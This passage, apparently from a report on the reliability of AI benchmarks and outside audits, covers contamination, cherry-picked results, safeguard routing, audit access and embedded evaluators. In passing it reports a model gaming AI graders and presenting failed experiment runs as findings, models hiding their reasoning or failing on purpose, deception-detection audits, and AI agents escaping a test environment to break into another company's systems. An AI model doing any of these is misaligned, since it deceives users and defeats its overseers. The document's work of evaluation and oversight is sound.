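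Software can mark a multiple-choice exam, but a report or a design needs a human or another AI model to judge it, and a model can learn to produce what the judge prefers. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

Finally, chance affects every score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, it is 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival model may be due to chance.

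### Two scores for o3, and who paid for the test

A company and an independent tester can honestly report very different scores for what appears to be the same model. In the best-documented case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its reasoning model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

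OpenAI's higher figure came from a run that used a lot of computing power, and its December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI used a later edition of the test, with 290 problems instead of 180. The released o3 was also a different model, tuned for use in products, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles. These differences could explain the gap without anyone having lied, but customers who relied on the headline figure got a model that solved fewer than half as many of the problems.

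Differences in set-up still complicate comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models on the same chart were tested under less favourable conditions. If OpenAI's products preserve reasoning in the same way, the score fairly represents Astra, but the chart still exaggerates the improvement over the older models.

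FrontierMath raised another problem because OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI acknowledged this publicly only when OpenAI announced the o3 result, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept that agreement.

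A company can benefit from such access without training on the questions. It can see which areas of mathematics the test covers, collect similar problems, and pick the version of its model that scores highest. As a safeguard, Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI so that it could compare a model's scores on the shared and withheld problems. But if a model gets half of 50 withheld problems right, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large advantage.

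### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it is supposed to work out. This can happen unintentionally, because companies train on enormous amounts of public text and code. The transparency index found that no company adequately reports this overlap, so outsiders must look for signs of it in a model's answers.

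OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned this setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

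OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three had memorised at least some of the material. Gemini recited details of one bug report and the exact correction, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. Outsiders can run this kind of check, since it requires only the benchmark and access to the models. A word-for-word recital is hard to explain unless the model saw the text in training, but it doesn't show how much memorisation raised the model's score, and a model that recites nothing may also have benefited from seeing the material.

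The benchmark's tests had also rejected some correct answers. One hidden test, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the bug report. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would therefore score around 84%, plus a few lucky guesses. A score far above that would suggest that the model had memorized answers.

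OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

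Problems like these are common. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on several benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Testers can limit contamination by using material too new for a model to have seen much of it. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game almost ten years old, and then its sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but only slightly so for the best human players, who win about 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Relative to these players, Astra did better at the sequel, the game it knew less about, which suggests it was not relying mainly on memory.

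### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Even with a clean test and an accurate score, a company can mislead people by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, asks users to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

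A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good and that their measured ratings differed only through independent, normally distributed errors. The probability that all 27 errors are below z standard errors is Φ(z)^27, where Φ is the normal distribution function, so the highest error has a median of 1.95 standard errors and an average of 2.0. Meta would therefore have overstated its model's rating by about two standard errors on average by publishing only the best result. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a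 standard error is about 11 points, so the best of the 27 would gain about 22 points by luck. That would raise its predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%.

Real versions differ in quality, so a company gains more than this by choosing among them. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain is genuine if the company releases the version that scored best. Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on the leaderboard, which was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena ranked it.

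Large companies also saw far more of the site's questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of similar questions. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and the Arena's operators disputed the findings. Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

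Such rules can't stop a company from choosing which benchmarks to advertise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI selected its charts for GPT-6.2 Astra to make the model look as good as possible, and that some include only OpenAI models.

### Which model is answering?

Two versions of Llama 4 shared one name. Testers of Claude Fable 5 faced a harder problem in June 2026, because the model answering could change from one question to the next.

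Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Before a request reached the model, classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) screened it for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Claude Code, the app some testers used, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal for flagged requests and could choose whether to send the request to Opus.

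*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores for Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% when Opus answered the flagged questions. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Opus's answers apparently accounted for the 37.6-point difference, about two fifths of the higher score.

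The higher score is close to what a customer who turns on the fallback will get, and the lower one applies to a customer who doesn't. Neither is the score Fable would get if it answered every question itself. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, about 35% of the tasks triggered the safeguards. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the tasks it was allowed to complete may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time, so the same tester might later get a different score.

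The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because it would not share its private questions under Anthropic's terms, which required every user to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

Anthropic at least told people about the switching, but customers usually can't see what a service is running. The operator might compress a model's weights to save money, update the model without changing its name, or substitute a cheaper one at busy times.

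Statisticians can detect some of these changes. A tester puts the same questions many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

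If the same model wrote both sets, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. To check whether chance could produce a result that large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random sets thousands of times and counts how often the result is at least as high.

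Gao and colleagues applied such a test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Different software or compression can also change the answers, so this does not prove bad faith.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. They can compare this month's service with last month's and detect a change, but they can't confirm that either one is the model the company described. They could also miss a switch like Fable's if they asked only harmless questions, because those would never trigger it.

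### Benchmark scores and real work

A benchmark score measures performance only on the kinds of task in the benchmark, even when testers know exactly which model they are testing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour tidy, self-contained tasks because software can mark them quickly, while real work is often messy and hard to mark.

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements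 on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the test if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

The tie is surprising because Astra is ahead on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1.

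Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models were roughly level on the index in November, but Fable scored 82% on Epoch AI's work and Astra scored 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

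A few tasks from one employer can't show which model is better in general. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. Astra leads on some other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Fable first overall, but puts Astra ahead in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes.

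| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, Fable at highest effort | 62 | 65 | Artificial Analysis |
| Interactive 3D scenes, rated by people | 1318 | 1271 | Artificial Analysis |
| Robotics | 79 | 75 | Artificial Analysis |
| Alignment tasks in GDPx | 37.6% | 9.3% | Mowshowitz |
| Epoch AI's own work | 65% | 82% | Hong |

The alignment tasks in GDPx measure, among other things, whether a model asks permission before acting and protects personal data. Astra scored four times as high as Fable on these tasks, but Mowshowitz considers Astra "pretty misaligned" because it often does something other than what the user wanted. The score and this judgment could both be accurate, since the tasks cover only some of what people mean by alignment.

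Models with similar index scores can also perform very differently on real work. In June, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 only 3.5% above Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that on real freelance projects, human judges found Fable's work at least as good as a paid professional's 15.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Opus.

### How large a deception could last?

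These faults make benchmarks a poor way to separate close rivals. They are much better for catching a company that passes off a weak model as a leading one. Such a company would have to fool several testers who write their own questions, and then the customers who try the model on their own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank at or near the top in tests by Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis (the firm behind GDPx), which each use a different collection of tasks. By Goldman's condition, this agreement is evidence that the models are strong, because the testers would probably not have agreed if the models were weak. The evidence is weaker where testers rely on the same public benchmarks, since one contaminated test can then mislead all of them. Meta's high ranking for Llama 4 drew complaints within days, because people could download the model and try it themselves.

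Private test questions are useful only while they stay private, which is hard to ensure with a closed model. Testers send every question to the company's computers, where the company could store it, and many have only a contract or a promise to prevent misuse. Testers can keep replacing old questions, but then scores from different dates are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.8 above 61 in June and its successor, Opus 5.5, at 59 in November. The newer model's score was lower most likely because Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in between.

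Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model solves a new, unpublished problem, it has the ability. If it fails, the tester may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too small a budget. Outsiders can therefore catch a company that understates a released model's abilities more easily than one that exaggerates them.

Outsiders can run these tests only on models they can send questions to, so they can't check the scores a company publishes for an unreleased model. In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using both Fable and the unreleased Mythos to automate much of their work, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Fable's scores gave outsiders a rough minimum for Mythos's abilities in many fields. But Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so its scores gave almost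 no information about Mythos in two of the areas where outsiders had most reason to worry.

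## Outside testers with special access

Companies sometimes let chosen outsiders test a model that the public can't use. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes Anthropic as saying in its 7 April 2026 announcement that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic cited these abilities as its reason for not releasing the model publicly, and gave access to only about 50 companies. Some critics dismissed the restriction as a PR move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

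These claims need different kinds of evidence. To check how good the model is at hacking, a tester has to use it. The developers of the affected software can check the flaws in their own code without the model. To find out how much help people gave the model, someone would have to see Anthropic's records.

### What each kind of access can show

A tester with only ordinary access learns how well the product works with its safeguards on. If the model refuses a request, as Claude Fable 5 did on cybersecurity, the tester can't tell whether the model could have done the task.

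The company can switch the safeguards off so that a tester can measure the model's underlying ability. The tester can then repeat the tests with the safeguards on to measure how much protection they give. Even with this access, a low score may only mean that the test was rushed. In 2025 the research organisation METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected higher scores from a more thorough effort.

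Companies often hide a model's raw reasoning from customers, but a tester who can read it can look for signs that the model cheated or failed a task on purpose. Finding no such signs proves less, because a model can leave out what led to its answer. Tests are also a weaker guide to a model's behaviour in ordinary use when the model suspects it is being tested, as AISI warned in December 2026.

A tester who has a model's weights can examine the calculations inside the model and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

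Internal records and interviews with staff are the main way to check what a company did. Interviews can reveal whether employees follow the company's written safety procedures. But a tester who can't choose which records to see may get only the flattering ones.

### How much does more access help?

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access in three artificial audits. They also varied how much data the auditor could collect and the size of the neural network the auditor used to analyse it.

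In one audit, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Seeing inside the model reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough. This makes sense because the difference lies in the model's answers, which an auditor can collect from outside.

In another audit, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the auditor could catch a dishonest developer who reported the model's response to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. They scored the auditor by the probability that it would find a randomly chosen dishonest response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's final answers, the auditor scored about 0.5 however much data it had. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added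 0.08 on average, and seeing all the model's layers added another 0.11.

For the last audit, the auditor had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, it scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, so seeing one layer helped more than having 30 times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98, and access to more layers added almost nothing.

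These detectors worked much less well on kinds of lie not included in their training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. An auditor with complete access could therefore wrongly declare a model honest. The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, so we can infer little about frontier models from their exact numbers. But they show that the right level of access depends on the claim, and that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data.

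### Who does the testing

Two of the main testers, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, are government bodies. They need AI companies' cooperation, though not their money. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, according to Tech Policy Press. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute in September 2026.

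American officials have examined several models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that they worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In June, the officials used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with Anthropic on security before allowing the models back.

The public learns little from these reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI and AISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but that was a Chinese model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House has finished a framework for evaluating advanced models and planned to show it only to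 the participating companies. The Next Web reports that an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review had shrunk to a voluntary 30-day window. Secrecy may keep companies from tuning their models to the government's tests, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether those tests are any good.

Private organisations have sometimes had deeper access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but none had editorial control. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report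 noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

METR had much less freedom when it investigated an incident at OpenAI later that year. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

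### The doubts about Mythos

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic's announcement for giving no false-positive rate, making no comparison with existing tools, and leaving unclear how much work people had done. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who used to lead AI research at Meta, dismissed the alarm. Other sceptics cited Stanislav Fort's experiment with small open-weight models.

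The false-positive rate matters because a list of thousands of suspected flaws is of little use if most of them don't exist. Developers would have to check every one, and could miss a real flaw among the false ones. Anthropic said that people had reviewed 198 of the findings. If 90% of a random sample that size were genuine, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, which is small enough for the sample to be informative. But the result would apply to the other findings only if Anthropic had chosen the 198 at random.

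Comparison with existing tools matters because security companies already sell software that searches code for flaws. If that software could have found the same flaws, the announcement is better evidence of neglected maintenance than of AI ability. The amount of human effort also matters, because an expert who picks the promising files, writes the instructions and discards the bad results may deserve much of the credit.

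### What AISI found

AISI tested the model itself, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a particular skill in isolation, so AISI also gave Mythos the 32-step simulated network attack that it later used to test GLM-5.2. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

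Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. A model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. Another simulation, of an industrial control system, gives better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version failed to complete it and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

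The scores may understate what Mythos can do. AISI limited each attempt at the network simulation to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. But the simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

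AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that the model's abilities were a real advance, since AISI designed its own tests and has no stake in Anthropic's sales. The results don't confirm the comparison with "all but the most skilled humans". AISI estimated how long its simulation would take human experts, but it did not report testing them against Mythos. It also didn't check the thousands of flaws.

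### What software developers found

Mozilla ran Mythos on Firefox's code for about two months. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to the blog bbdinvestors (2026). Mozilla said there were very few false positives, according to an Ars Technica story reposted by aiflow (2026). Mozilla could check each report against its own code, and it had little reason to accept false ones because it had to fix the flaws itself. The total doesn't show how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

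Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a less impressive result. Mythos flagged five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. He saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools, including AI ones. Whatschat quotes his view that AI analysers are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional ones were.

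Five reports are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, since one genuine flaw in five is consistent with a true rate of genuine flaws anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. But even that range is hard to reconcile with "almost none" of the Firefox reports being false, so the rate probably depends on the software and on how people filter the reports. Anthropic has said that for errors in how a program uses memory, ordinary software can separate real bugs from false ones, and that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model reported to Firefox were genuine. Other AI tools had also already searched curl, so fewer flaws may have been left to find.

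Security companies with early access supplied some of the missing comparisons. A team of ten experts at XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests, found that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The Decoder reports that XBOW called Mythos "a major advance" but found it weaker at tasks that needed judgment. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.5 often did as well or better when given more time, and still cost less. These comparisons are with other AI models, so they only partly answer Khlaaf's question about existing tools.

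Tenable, a security company, spent more than 500 hours testing Anthropic's Mythos model. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, it attributes the results to the combination of the model, specially built software, detailed context and expert supervision. This conclusion suits a company that sells security software and expertise, but it also suggests that Anthropic's own results may have depended on skilled people.

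Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of models' dangerous abilities, said partners had used Mythos to find, within weeks, many thousands of vulnerabilities of "estimated" high or critical severity. He also expected Mythos to look "quite dumb" next to newer models within a year. The evidence from AISI, Mozilla and XBOW makes it very hard to dismiss Mythos as a marketing invention, but outsiders have not confirmed how many flaws it found in total, how serious they were, or how little help it needed.

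### What the published hashes can prove

Anthropic couldn't safely describe flaws that developers had not yet fixed, so for some of them it published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second document that produces the same string.

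Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the document that describes it. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that the document existed when Anthropic published the hash and that nobody has changed it since.

A match doesn't prove the document is true. Anthropic could have hashed a mistaken report, or credited the model with a flaw that a person had found. Outsiders still have to look for the flaw in the software version in use at the time. A company could also publish hashes of 100 doubtful findings and later reveal only the 20 that turned out right, so readers should count the hashes it never explains.

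### From testing a model to auditing a company

AISI tested a model, but many questions about Mythos concern what Anthropic's staff did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. It warns that an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is safe but never learn that staff use a version with fewer safeguards.

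A review of outside testing in December 2025 found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and that those with more usually worked under confidential contracts. It also found that companies updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to retest them, and that some system cards didn't name the outside testers.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but must assume the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

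| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Access added at this level | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with and without safeguards; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; test logs; compute records; interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
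| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered chips |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check for cherry-picked results. Such an audit could have checked Anthropic's 72% success rate against Firefox, and perhaps how much people had helped. Money is not the main obstacle, since even at $600,000, an AAL-1 audit would cost less than a five-thousandth of a $3.5 billion training run.

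Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. According to METR, Anthropic let it see an unredacted internal critique of the report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the argument's most important assumptions, but couldn't publish the replies. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

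In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that conduct such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more of them. This interest is a reason to check the cost and feasibility estimates closely, but it doesn't weaken the argument that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety.

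### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Six days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and evaluators set out what they thought such a programme would need.

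The letter asks companies to choose evaluators that they don't own, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, keep full editorial control, and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they criticise the company. The company could redact only a few kinds of information, such as trade secrets and customers' data, and only for a limited time.

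The main dispute soon became who would control what evaluators published. Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic admitted approving reports from new evaluators. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since some of the industry's secrets may fit into a few lines of code. But Reuters also cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that the information companies want to protect can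 be what readers need to judge a risk.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but for other findings it could mean that the public hears about a problem too late for it to affect anyone's decisions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four embedded assessors. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR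 will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The terms differ from those of METR's earlier work, as the following comparison shows.

| Assessment | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, risks at four companies | One month | Companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish |
| METR, Hugging Face incident | Six days | Seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model; redactions |
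| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No published results on internal-only models; redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently; redactions |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, and can report which requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

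This arrangement falls short of the open letter in several ways. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the letter would allow. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because the public will learn nothing new about those models even though an independent tester will have used one.

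Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four choices good and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to, but he says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also said it fell far short. By 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo can at least tell the public about such limits, so that readers don't mistake an incomplete investigation for a clean result.

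The testers' independence is also in dispute. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Many of its members worry about AI risk, so those ties might make an evaluator too quick to see danger. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, worries instead that evaluators will be too lenient with companies. He argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on conflicts of interest overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, pending job offers, and donors' undisclosed stakes in those companies.

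Bak-Coleman also points out that no rule about payment removes the value of being invited back. An unpaid evaluator that needs access to the next model still has a reason to avoid offending the company. The problem is worse when the company picks the evaluators. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) finds that people also have many doubts about the science behind the tests, and independence would not fix that.

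### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Cryptography may eventually let companies prove some claims without showing an evaluator their secrets. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. An AI company would publish a hash of the model's weights, then run the model on a test and produce a proof that those weights gave the reported answers. Anyone could check the proof without learning the weights.

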